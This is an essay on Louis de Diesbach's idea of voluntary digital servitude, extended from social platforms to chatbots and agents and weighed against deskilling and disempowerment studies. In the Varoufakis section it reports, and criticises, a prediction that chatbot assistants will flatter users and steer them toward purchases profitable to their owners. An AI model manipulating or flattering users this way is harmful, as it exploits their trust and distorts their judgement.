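# Louis de Diesbach on AI tools and voluntary digital servitude

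## Voluntary servitude and social platforms, up to 2023

Louis de Diesbach is a Belgian ethicist of technology who writes in French. In his first book, *Liker sa servitude* ("Liking One's Servitude", FYP éditions), he asks why people accept submission to digital platforms, the online services, such as social networks, that connect users and usually earn money from their attention and data. The title draws on "voluntary servitude", the name that the sixteenth-century French lawyer and writer Étienne de La Boétie gave to subjection that lasts because the subjects keep supporting it rather than because force compels them. De Diesbach's later work deals with chatbots and other generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request.

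De Diesbach trained as a philosopher and has both worked in business and written about it. delaware's *Louis de Diesbach*, an undated page on an IT company's website, describes him as a consultant at Boston Consulting Group. More recently he has been senior expert in AI ethics and governance at Euroclear, a company that settles securities trades, according to Freeman's *Who is Louis de Diesbach?*. This is a promotional profile from a firm that ranks online creators, though such profiles usually get job titles right. He followed *Liker sa servitude* with *Bonjour ChatGPT*, which he published with de Brabandère in March 2024, and *Faussaires algorithmiques* ("Algorithmic Forgers"), whose subtitle, according to Digital Lab's *Artificial Creativity*, is a question about whether artificial intelligence will replace artists. He also has a column, "La Tech Entre les Lignes" ("Tech Between the Lines"),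 on the French podcast Trench Tech.

### La Boétie's argument

La Boétie (1530–1563), best known as the friend whom Montaigne mourned, wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* when he was 16 or 18, by the usual guess. It came out in 1576, after his death. Its second title, *Contr'un*, means "Anti-One", and the "One" is the king, tyrant or dictator who rules the many. According to The New Criterion, La Boétie was puzzled about why the many permit this.

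La Boétie answers that a tyrant cannot hold down everyone else by himself. He is not strong enough to force them, nor good enough for them to follow him out of admiration. His power must therefore come from the people he rules, who supply the soldiers, the taxes and the informers. The philosopher Eric Fourneret (2016), in *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l'information*, sums this up by saying that obedience creates power, rather than the reverse. This means nobody needs to attack the tyrant. If people stop supporting him, he falls, in La Boétie's image, like a colossus that has lost its base. Lucet (2018), in *(In)actualiser*, places the line "Resolve to serve no more, and you are free" at the head of a study of the essay's influence on the German anarchist Gustav Landauer.

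This is a strong claim, and it seems to hold only if the ruler has no source of power apart from his subjects and the subjects withdraw their support more or less together. If a lone peasant stops paying taxes, the ruler can send soldiers funded by everyone else's.

The political philosopher Thierry Ménissier (2021), in *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, counts five reasons in La Boétie's *Le discours de la servitude volontaire* why people do not take their freedom when it is so easy to obtain. The first is habit. La Boétie grants that force usually subdued the first generation, but argues that those born later see subjection as normal and do willingly what their forebears did under constraint. He compares them to race horses, who "first bite the bit and later like it" and end up prancing in their harness. He considered this a deformation, because he believed that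 human beings are born to be free and must lose even the memory of freedom before they can serve contentedly.

The second cause is that people lack practice in criticism, which gets worse when they have no common place to talk and are left alone with their doubts. The third is a taste for amusement. The essay's best-known example is the city of Sardis, where Cyrus, facing a revolt, opened brothels, taverns and public games instead of stationing an army. The fourth is that people are credulous, and the tyrant works on his reputation until they feel devoted to him.

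The last cause, which La Boétie calls the real secret of domination, is a chain of interest. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share in the plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, six thousand under the six hundred, and so on, until a great many people have a small stake in the arrangement and someone beneath them to dominate. The political scientist Béatrice Hibou (2023) takes the title of *« Le tyran asservit ses sujets les uns par les autres »* ("the tyrant enslaves his subjects through each other") from this part of the argument. She reads the essay alongside her own research on the debt economy of Tunisia in the 1990s and on modern bureaucracy. On her reading, power works less through fear than through daily life, often painlessly, and exploits people's dependence on one another. Responsibility becomes so diffuse that it is hard to say who keeps the system going.

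La Boétie calls servitude "voluntary" in the unusual sense that the subjects themselves support the tyrant and could stop. This claim is weaker than saying they chose servitude as one chooses a trade, and harder to deny. A person who grows up under a tyrant, and learns from everyone nearby that things have always been so, has not made that kind of choice.

### From the tyrant to the news feed

Writers on digital life drew on La Boétie well before de Diesbach did. FYP éditions itself had published Philippe Vion-Dury's *La Nouvelle servitude volontaire*, on the political project of Silicon Valley, in 2016. La Boétie appealed partly because the standard account of online power was incomplete. It was based on the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so learn to police themselves. In *Panopticism is not Enough*, Alberto Romele and colleagues observe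 that critical studies of social media based on this model kept increasing while people's behaviour online hardly changed. Their hypothesis is that users submit willingly, as well as being victims of force or trickery, which would explain why exposing the surveillance does so little to end it. They then apply this idea to privacy, the value people usually set against surveillance.

The hypothesis is reasonable, but unchanged behaviour is weak evidence for it. People might also stay because leaving is difficult, because they never heard the criticism, or because they heard it and decided that the service was worth the drawbacks. Romele and his colleagues allow for some of this, since they treat willing submission as an addition to force and deceit rather than a replacement for them.

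Other writers located the willingness in desire. Chemillier (2020), in *Les nouvelles servitudes*, reviews a book by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt on what Harcourt calls the society of exposure. Harcourt describes technologies that reshape what people want, whereas older theories described control from outside. In his account, people freely subject themselves to their phones, tablets and computers and contribute to their own surveillance. The philosopher Roger-Pol Droit, in *Connexion permanente, servitude volontaire*, defends using a text as old as La Boétie's on similar grounds. He argues that La Boétie was writing about power, domination and desire, which matter more to the question than the machines do.

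Fourneret is more careful, and his article is probably the most useful of the group because he asks whether the comparison is justified at all. He begins with the critics. Serge Proulx and Mary Jane Kwok Choon, for instance, had argued that social networks offer an illusion of freedom, and they gave two examples from Facebook. News Feed picks up whatever a user adds to a profile and passes it to all the user's contacts, who comment, share or press "Like", which prompts further reactions. Beacon collected data on purchases, including those on partner sites, in order to target advertising. Proulx and Kwok Choon concluded that one may speak of voluntary servitude in the service of digital capitalism. (Beacon is an awkward example for them. Facebook closed it in 2009 after users protested and sued, so at least some of the subjects did refuse.)

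Fourneret then applies La Boétie's structure to the digital case, and some of it fits. Digital tools enter people's lives without violence, through entertainment, leisure and habit. They meet real needs, such as warning a traveller about a blocked road in time to find another route. The smartphone combines so many of these services, from the camera to the bank account, that Fourneret calls it an extension of ourselves. He considers this a form of dependence, even though nobody imposed it. Economic pressure sustains the dependence, because a business that wants customers now has little choice about being online.

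That last observation shows how deep the dependence goes, but deeper dependence also looks less voluntary. Fourneret himself writes that no one is obliged to use digital tools, but that their ubiquity makes them practically unavoidable. A shopkeeper who needs a website to survive is closer to someone under economic constraint than to La Boétie's contented horse.

De Diesbach concludes that a structure of servitude does appear, with limits. His main objection to the critics is that they forget that human beings are technical by nature, and he wants the debate to focus on how people relate to their tools rather than on denouncing or defending them. The objection has some force. La Boétie could call servitude a deformation because he held that people are born free of masters, but nobody is born free of tools in that sense, and depending on a tool is not in itself a loss of freedom. To show that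 dependence is servitude, one has to show that someone behind the tool holds power over the user.

Ménissier looks for that power in the "algorithmic society", by which he means both exchanges on digital networks and everyday activity that computers assist. The systems are opaque to their users. The companies behind the networks try to maximize both users' attention and their comfort, which includes sparing them whatever might offend their opinions. Ménissier calls the outcome a kind of digital opium and fears a new conformism. He relies on other authors for the claim that networks shut people in bubbles of agreeable content, and does not test it himself. The parallel with Sardis is still clear enough, as is the one with La Boétie's isolated subjects, who have nowhere to reason together.

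Ménissier also acknowledges that the idea of digital voluntary servitude is not yet stable, because scholars have only begun to describe the new forms of digital power and because the concept of freedom is itself shifting, so it is unclear what the servants are supposed to have lost. In his account, users have legal rights and wide access to technology, but technical and social conditions leave their freedom largely formal. They also use services without knowing how these work or what harm producing them does to society and the environment. This makes it hard to call their servitude "voluntary", at least if consent requires knowing what one consents to, and Ménissier speaks of "obscure" forms of complicity.

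### The diagnosis in *Liker sa servitude*

In his book, de Diesbach asks why people accept submission to platforms, and the title suggests part of an answer. "Liker" is the French verb for pressing the "Like" button. Pressing it expresses pleasure and also tells the platform what the user enjoys, so users serve the platform while enjoying themselves. Only the question and the title can be attributed to the book with certainty. The rest of the diagnosis given here is reconstructed from La Boétie and writers who have applied his ideas to digital technology, and de Diesbach may not take every step in the same way.

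Fourneret's list of what users give up is a fair start: their location, their purchases, emails that private companies store, medical details and card numbers. This loss of privacy is not yet servitude, because a person can be thoroughly exposed and still decide everything for herself. Servitude requires a loss of autonomy, the capacity to form one's own judgements and act on them. Fourneret quotes the security scholar Solange Ghernaouti, who holds that the big platform companies aim to influence users, decide their choices and predict their actions, "in a word, to enslave them", for money. This claim concerns the companies' aims, and none of these authors measures how far the companies succeed.

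In return, users get contact with other people, recognition, and convenience, meaning the time, effort or discomfort that a tool saves them. These are better goods than the taverns of Sardis. It is hard to describe someone who looks at the whole bargain and finds it fair as a servant, so anyone applying La Boétie's argument has to explain why that person's satisfaction should not settle the matter. La Boétie would reply with his example of the horse, which shows that contentment proves little when habit has produced it. But this reply could be used to dismiss any contentment, so it needs some independent sign that habit has distorted the person's judgement, such as users saying that they want to stop but not stopping.

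The master is the hardest part of La Boétie's account to apply to platforms. He describes a single tyrant, whereas writers on digital servitude describe a handful of companies, usually Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. Domination, in the sense of being subject to another's unchecked power even when that power is not used, describes the relation fairly well, because a company can change its terms, or what its users see, without asking them. The chain of interest also has a counterpart, though ordinary users fit it poorly. Someone who presses "Like" draws a friend back to the site but gains no plunder or rank. Advertisers and people who earn their living from an online audience are much closer to La Boétie's six hundred and six thousand, since they profit from the platform and have reason to keep others on it.

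Fourneret reports the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's view that most people who stay on social platforms know the drawbacks and accept them. Habit explains some of this, and generations matter here as they did for La Boétie. A teenager who joins the network that the whole class already uses never faced the choice that its first users did. Facebook's early users differ from the first generation in the *Discourse* because they joined for a convenient service and were not conquered by force.

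But other people may matter more than habit. La Boétie addresses "Resolve to serve no more" to a multitude. A single user who leaves a network loses touch with everyone on it, while the company loses next to nothing. Every member of a group may prefer that all of them leave, and yet all may stay because nobody gains by going first. Their staying would be voluntary in La Boétie's sense, since together they could end it, even though none of them would be making a mistake or enjoying their servitude. This diagnosis differs from the one in the title, in which a person has come to like servitude and needs to change a habit. People who are waiting for each other need some way to leave at the same time.

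## From social platforms to chatbots, from 2024

Anyone can give up a chatbot without waiting for others to do the same, because quitting doesn't cut them off from their friends. A chatbot also works just as well for a student whose whole class has stopped using it. So if people end up in something like servitude to chatbots, the cause probably lies mostly in their own habits rather than in waiting for others to quit. The diagnosis in the title of *Liker sa servitude*, that a person comes to like serving, may therefore suit chatbots better than social networks.

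### *Bonjour ChatGPT* and the need to humanise machines

De Diesbach turned to chatbots in *Bonjour ChatGPT*, a 160-page book that Mardaga published after ChatGPT had gained more than a hundred million users within weeks. Booksellers list Luc de Brabandère, a Belgian philosopher who writes about business, as a co-author. But the publisher's description refers to "the author" in the singular, so de Brabandère may have had a smaller part, such as writing a preface.

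In the subtitle, de Brabandère and de Diesbach name ethics, anthropomorphism (attributing human traits such as understanding or intention to a machine) and the human future as their subjects. They ask why people need to humanise these technologies, whether any boundary between humans and technology remains, and how AI will change the way people relate to robots and to each other. They draw on philosophy, anthropology, history and psychology.

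In *Technologie et création*, a note for the Belgian publishers' association ADEB, de Diesbach (2025) divides making an artwork into generation, creation and intention. Generation means producing the text, image or melody by combining patterns from existing data. Machines can excel at it, though de Diesbach considers it only the last stage of a much more complex process. Creation covers ideas, styles and variations, and AI can help an artist with these as a brush or editing software does. Intention is what the artist wants to express and to whom, and he holds that a machine cannot have any.

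He adds that the public often resists works made purely by algorithms, just as it resists machine-written fan letters or love letters, because people want to encounter another person and their intention. He cites no survey or experiment for this. It sounds right for love letters, but it's less obvious for a birthday greeting from a colleague.

De Diesbach is clearest about human choice in the note, where he writes that the real question is what people choose to do with the machine, and that technology must remain a means rather than an end. He does not oppose the technology, and in a podcast interview that delaware summarises, he discusses AI as a possible lever for social progress. He does not mention servitude in the note, so the argument extending his first book to chatbots is a reconstruction, and he might reject parts of it.

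### From saved effort to dependence

The reconstruction has five steps. In the example used here, a woman has to write to a friend whose father has died, and she cannot find the words.

1. The tool saves effort. A chatbot produces a decent letter in seconds and spares her an hour of false starts.
2. The user delegates. The first time, she describes the father to the chatbot and rewrites half of the draft. By the tenth letter she types a name and an occasion and sends the result as it stands.
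3. Delegation becomes habit. She now opens the chatbot before she has thought about what she wants to tell anyone.
4. Doing without the tool grows costly. She is out of practice at starting from a blank page, and her own sentences look clumsy to her beside the chatbot's. It has also stored her earlier letters, her friends' names and the tone she prefers, all of which she would have to supply again elsewhere.
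5. The user still calls the arrangement a choice. Nobody has forced her, and she could pick up a pen tonight.

Only the first step is clearly de Diesbach's. He calls machine generation useful, fast and sometimes impressive. His three stages also help describe the second step, because the woman first hands over generation, then creation, and by the tenth letter perhaps some of the intention. The third step applies La Boétie's point about habit to a new case. The fourth and fifth are reconstruction, although other writers have made similar claims. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a conversation with the philosopher Anne Alombert and the digital-policy specialist Henri Verdier, one participant remarks that people become dependent on the technology.

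If the chain of steps is right, people consent through a series of small, convenient decisions. Sending each letter this way makes sense at the time, but she never decides whether she wants to be someone who no longer writes to her friends. Her claim in the fifth step is therefore true of any single letter but doubtful for the arrangement as a whole.

Still, each step makes the next more likely, not certain. Many people let a chatbot write their business email but still write to their mothers themselves. The fourth step most needs evidence because it depends partly on how much skill people lose when a tool does the work, which researchers have begun to test in experiments. Even where people do lose skill, the loss may be temporary, since someone who has forgotten how to write a letter of condolence can probably relearn it with practice.

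De Diesbach's remark about love letters suggests that recipients might break the chain if they can tell that a machine wrote the letter and they mind. But the sender saves an hour by using the chatbot and, as long as the recipient doesn't know, has a reason to hide it and little reason to stop.

### Platforms, chatbots and agents

Some chatbots have become agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as sending email or buying things, instead of only answering questions. The personal agents of late 2026 do this through the user's own accounts. Social platforms, chatbots and agents all save users trouble, but they differ in what users give up and why leaving is hard.

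| | Social platform | Chatbot | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gives up | Attention and data | Judgement, and usually data | Judgement, data and the last word on individual actions |
| What makes leaving costly | Friends who stay behind | Lost practice and stored context | Lost practice, stored context and tasks that someone must take back |
| Who gains power | The platform company and its advertisers | The company that runs the model | The company that runs the agent, and perhaps sellers who can influence its purchases |

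With chatbots, judgement matters more than attention. A social platform company decides which of other people's words a user sees, while a chatbot company can influence the words she sends to others under her own name, and she may come to hold the opinions she has sent. This power is more intimate but less visible, because nobody can compare what she sent with what she would have written without the chatbot.

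Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a social network in that nobody else has to leave too, but it can be harder because, unlike people who leave a network, users may find they have lost an ability. At work, other people's choices still matter. A translator who gives up AI while competitors keep using it will be slower than they are, and clients will notice. The translator's position is close to that of the shopkeeper who needs a website, and it is about as awkward to call it voluntary.

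Agents take the second step much further. With a chatbot, the woman at least decides that a letter is due and presses "send". She could let an agent watch her calendar and inbox, detect that a friend has had a baby, write and send the congratulations, and order flowers. She would then have delegated noticing the birth, which on de Diesbach's account belongs to intention, the one stage he reserves for humans. That noticing is arguably most of what the friend values in a letter. The agent can do all this without an intention of its own, as long as she has given it standing permission to act as though she had one.

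However, a person who tells an agent what to do, sets limits and checks the results is exercising judgement, as a good manager does, and she may spend the hours she saves with the friend in person. Whether she loses any autonomy depends on how much she keeps checking, and the third step gives some reason to expect that she will check less over time.

### Is it any different from hiring an accountant?

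An accountant's client goes through the same five steps. The accountant saves her a miserable weekend, so she hands over her tax return, and then does so every year. After ten years she can no longer fill one in herself, and a new accountant would have to learn her affairs from the beginning. She calls this a choice, and nobody thinks she is a servant.

The five steps therefore cannot be enough to establish servitude, and neither can dependence. In the discussion in La Grande Conversation, Verdier cites biologists who say that learning to read connects areas of the brain that deal with sight and hearing. Literate people depend on writing so thoroughly that it has changed their brains, and most are glad of it.

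One answer is that the accountant and the chatbot company hold different kinds of power over the people who rely on them. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, explains the political theory this answer depends on. On the common liberal view, people are free when nobody interferes with them. Maas prefers the republican view, on which people are free only if they control any interference that might occur. Domination alone therefore makes people unfree, as in the standard example of a slave with an easygoing master. Maas also cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compare the power of the big technology companies to a loaded gun on a table that the wrong person might pick up.

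Maas finds three sources of domination in AI systems. The people who develop and deploy a system, whom Maas calls the "shapers", make decisions that affect everyone else. Technical limits, such as the "black box" character of many models, leave gaps in accountability. Wider social structures strengthen the shapers and make their decisions harder for the people affected to contest.

Maas developed this account for AI in sectors such as healthcare and public administration, but it applies fairly well to the letters. An accountant owes the woman professional duties, has to explain the return if she asks, and can lose her as a client or be sued. A chatbot company can change how its model writes, or what it recommends, for all its users overnight. If the woman notices that her letters have become blander, she is unlikely to learn why, and she has no say in the change. This is true even though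 she signed up freely, because domination depends on what the company can do to her, not on whether she agreed. This is the most useful part of Maas's account for the servitude argument because it explains how a contented user could still be unfree.

The answer fails in two places, though. A patient can rarely choose the software a hospital uses, but the letter writer can cancel her subscription and try a competitor. A company has little power over someone who can leave so easily. The accountant comparison therefore still holds for an occasional user, and Maas's reply becomes stronger only as the fourth step makes leaving harder.

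The second failure seems more serious. If the woman ran a freely downloadable model on her own laptop, no company could change it, read her letters or raise the price, so the provider would have no power over her. She might still delegate every letter and lose just as much practice, and she might stop working out for herself what she thinks of her friends. That would be a loss of autonomy, which can happen without domination by a provider or any other master. The word "servitude" covers both domination and loss of autonomy, but fixing one may leave the other untouched.

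### Varoufakis on enthusiastic consent

The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis has no doubt that there is a master. Maas cites his earlier thesis of "technofeudalism", that people serve online platforms much as serfs served their lords, with Uber drivers giving their work and Facebook users their data. *AI and the false consciousness trap* (Varoufakis, 2026) extends the idea to chatbots and comes close to La Boétie in describing a slavery to which people will have consented enthusiastically.

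His argument is based on anthropomorphism. People have always attributed minds to things, and he admits to calling his motorcycle "her". Chatbots make the habit much harder to resist because they converse. After talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the biologist Richard Dawkins declared that it was conscious. Varoufakis expects such assistants soon to know each user's worries and past moods, and to anticipate their objections. The assistants' owners could then steer people towards the purchases that leave the owners the greatest surplus. He argues that users who believed a conscious mind understood them would not resent this, and would mistake its flattery for helpful affirmation.

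Comfort plays a different role here than in the five steps. The woman with the letters wanted to save an hour, but Varoufakis's users want company and someone who understands them. In La Boétie's terms, she shows the force of habit, while they are closer to the credulous subjects who grow devoted to a tyrant. Their consent also rests on a belief Varoufakis considers false, so it looks more like the result of deception than a free agreement. Sellers may contribute to that deception. *Intelligence artificielle et anthropomorphisme* (Ologeanu-Taddei, 2025) sets out to demystify the anthropomorphic picture of AI that accompanies the promotion of generative AI to the general public.

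Varoufakis gives little evidence that people who believe a chatbot is conscious will obey it. Dawkins was impressed, but that doesn't mean he was docile. One of Varoufakis's own examples suggests the opposite. He writes that when his printer gives him trouble, he is almost convinced that it has it in for him. Attributing a mind to the printer made him suspicious of it, and a user who thought of a chatbot as a company's employee might become suspicious too.

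He is also more certain about consciousness than his argument justifies. He grants that it is increasingly impossible to establish that chatbots are not conscious, yet he says at the end that he is glad they remain "stochastic parrots", a phrase de Diesbach also uses and credits to Bender and Gebru. If a belief would suit the owners of AI companies, that is a reason to examine it carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

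Varoufakis's point about property is stronger because it holds whether or not chatbots are conscious. If they are, he argues, letting companies own them legitimises a new army of slaves. If they are not, the belief that they are helps the owners treat people's minds as an extension of their property. He sees the same interests behind Argentine president Javier Milei's plan for a law that would let AI systems set up companies, own assets, hire employees and donate to political campaigns. He thinks such companies are still a long way off and reads the plan as a favour to the technology's current owners.

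The prediction is in tension with de Diesbach's claim that people today want to meet other people and not machines. Both could be right if the need to humanise technology, the theme of *Bonjour ChatGPT*, is strong enough. People who want to meet a being with intentions may attribute intentions to a machine that has none, and then feel that they have met somebody. Someone who firmly regards a chatbot as software avoids that mistake but can still form the habit in the third step, which requires no false belief about the machine.

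## Judgement and skill, 2025 and 2026

In his note for the publishers' association ADEB, dated 13 November 2025, de Diesbach calls AI a "stochastic parrot", meaning a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Of his three stages of creative work, he reserves only intention for humans. A machine, he argues, does not choose to upset norms or to bear witness to an emotion. He quotes Picasso's remark that computers are useless because they can only give answers. Even in the creation stage, he argues, AI depends on its training data and "recomposes" rather than making something from nothing.

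The note can be connected with servitude only by inference, but there are some grounds for doing so. De Diesbach warns that algorithms may lock people into certainties and standards, and he calls creation an act of freedom. A letter writer who stops asking what she wants to express has given up the only part of the work he considers human. He does not claim that this is happening or say how often it does.

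### Whether AI only recombines its data

By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. The systems could not have copied these proofs from their training data, because nobody had found them yet. If de Diesbach uses "recomposing" to mean that machines cannot produce anything new, these proofs show that he is wrong. He could answer that each proof still combines known definitions, theorems and rules of inference. But a human mathematician's proof does too, and we still credit her with creating something, so "recomposing" in this broader sense does not distinguish machines from people.

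AI does have an advantage in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line but cannot check whether a novel is good. De Diesbach may still be right about most machine-written fiction, but that claim is narrower than the one in the note and would need evidence about fiction.

The proofs barely weaken his claim about intention, because a system can prove a conjecture without wanting to tell anyone, and a person can be the one who decides that the conjecture matters. But the claim is hard to test. De Diesbach does not specify what a machine would have to do to count as having an intention, so it is unclear whether any output could change his mind.

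The servitude argument doesn't depend on either claim. When a tool is weak, people keep doing some of the work themselves because they have to correct it. As the tool improves, they have more reason to delegate and less reason to check, so the habit of delegating should form more easily with a system that proves theorems than with one that only parrots text. A better tool also makes a lost skill matter less, at least while the tool is available. The argument therefore depends on whether people lose abilities they need.

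### What people fail to learn

"Deskilling" means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. Most of the experiments concern people who never acquire the ability.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school pupils access to chatbots in mathematics lessons. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish school in autumn 2023. Teachers first reviewed a topic. Depending on their class, pupils then practised with only notes and textbook, with a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 ("GPT Base"), or with a version that had safeguards ("GPT Tutor"). For GPT Tutor, teachers supplied the solutions and common mistakes, and the researchers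 instructed the model to give hints but not the answer. Everyone then sat an exam without any help.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the book group, with about 27% of the marks compared with about 32%. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the book group.

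When Bastani and colleagues tested GPT Base on the practice problems, it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. They nevertheless attribute the harm mainly to pupils using it as a "crutch" rather than to its mistakes. A more accurate model would therefore probably not have removed the harm, though the hints did.

The exam came straight after the practice, so it shows that pupils learned less that day, not that they lost earlier knowledge. They also did not choose the chatbot or have to give it up, so the question of servitude remains open. The pupils' misjudgement of their own learning is closer to La Boétie's argument. Those in the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. This is an independent sign of distorted judgement, which the example of the contented horse lacked, but it is a modest one because the pupils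 had used the tool in only a few lessons.

Skilled workers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On average, the assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the assisted group) and had to work out what had gone wrong. If that is how they learned, users of a more capable assistant would learn even less, because they would have fewer errors to fix.

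Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they used the AI. Four who delegated everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and no one's job depended on the result.

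In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. This suggests that a rule against a convenient tool will not do much by itself. It is not evidence of dependence, because the participants were crowd workers who presumably wanted to finish quickly.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people keep trying after they lose AI help. In three experiments with 1,222 participants, they gave some people an AI assistant for a short set of problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had not solved 74% and skipped 11%. The comparison was skewed because the researchers had excluded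 people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI had helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they replaced this rule with a test beforehand. The gap in correct answers narrowed, with 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for those who had not, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so Liu and colleagues probably measured a mixture of missed practice and reluctance to do by hand what a machine had done a minute earlier. That reluctance is closer to habit than to lost skill, and so closer to what the servitude argument requires, but the experiments do not show whether it lasts until the next day. In the second experiment, the 61% who reported mainly asking for answers did worst afterwards, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had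 AI.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test they took without it straight afterwards. Some students broke the rules on that test, but this explains at most a modest part of the gain. A week later, the group that had been allowed AI was still 5.1 points ahead and wrote clearer essays unaided.

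The disagreement may be due to the tasks. A chatbot can explain gene editing to someone who then remembers the explanation, whereas learning to solve fractions requires practice. How students used the AI also mattered. About half of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had it explain things, and their gains on the test lasted. About a third had it do the work, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they no longer had the AI. Incentives may explain why fewer people asked for answers outright than in Liu's second experiment. Contractor and Reyes told students that their payment depended on their performance, while Liu and colleagues told participants that it did not.

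So having the tool does not automatically lead people to delegate. People who want to learn something can use a chatbot to learn it, and the servitude argument needs a reason why they would stop wanting to. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether people shift over months from asking questions to requesting finished answers. The closest evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's study, where four programmers began with a question or two and ended up delegating all the code within 35 minutes.

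### Whether experts lose what they had

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had already mastered colonoscopy, at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The AI system recognises images and does not generate text, so the study applies only indirectly to chatbots.

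The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this was a short before-and-after comparison in one country. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered. The review treats the result as an early signal, which seems right.

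Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same decline. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, which is not a significant change. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, and afterwards were not significantly better or worse than before. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the different results.

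Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people stop using the tool. That would be good news for the woman with the condolence letters. It would also count against the philosopher Anne Alombert's claim, in La Grande Conversation, that areas of the brain people stop using are hard to mobilise again. Alombert cites an MIT preprint on the "cognitive debt" of ChatGPT users, which Liu and colleagues list among the studies with small samples.

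The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors even while they had it, perhaps because some disliked it and paid it little attention. Doctors who never relied on the tool would have had no dependence to recover from. Several of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. A smaller study had more encouraging results for training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study compared only six doctors.

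Even a lasting decline in doctors' skill would not be voluntary servitude, because the centres introduced the AI and the doctors did not drift into using it through a series of convenient choices. A missed adenoma still harms the patient.

### Judgement in real conversations

Experiments like these can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Companies can observe millions of users but do not see what those users could do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock-formation gap" and concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

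In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as happening when a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or when her value judgements or actions stop reflecting her own values. This is close to a loss of autonomy and differs from deskilling. In their view, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not power. Deferring to someone else need not be disempowering either.

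That distinction helps the servitude argument because it identifies which lost skills matter. A programmer who forgets how a software library works can look it up, but someone who no longer works out what she thinks of a friend has lost part of her judgement, and better machine-written letters cannot restore it.

A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe kind, in which the chatbot might severely distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The classifier's ratings were usually within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, which leaves some room for error.

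Some of the severe cases resemble the letter writer at her tenth letter. Users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, received complete messages with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them almost unchanged. In around 50 conversations, users came back after sending messages the AI had drafted or coached, and many regretted it. The researchers report phrases such as "It wasn't me." The true number is probably higher, since people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

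These users willingly asked for verdicts and scripts, and seldom pushed back. But a single conversation cannot show whether someone has formed a habit or could do without the tool, and the data come from one company's product. A charge of domination would also require evidence that the company gained power over its users, which the data do not provide.

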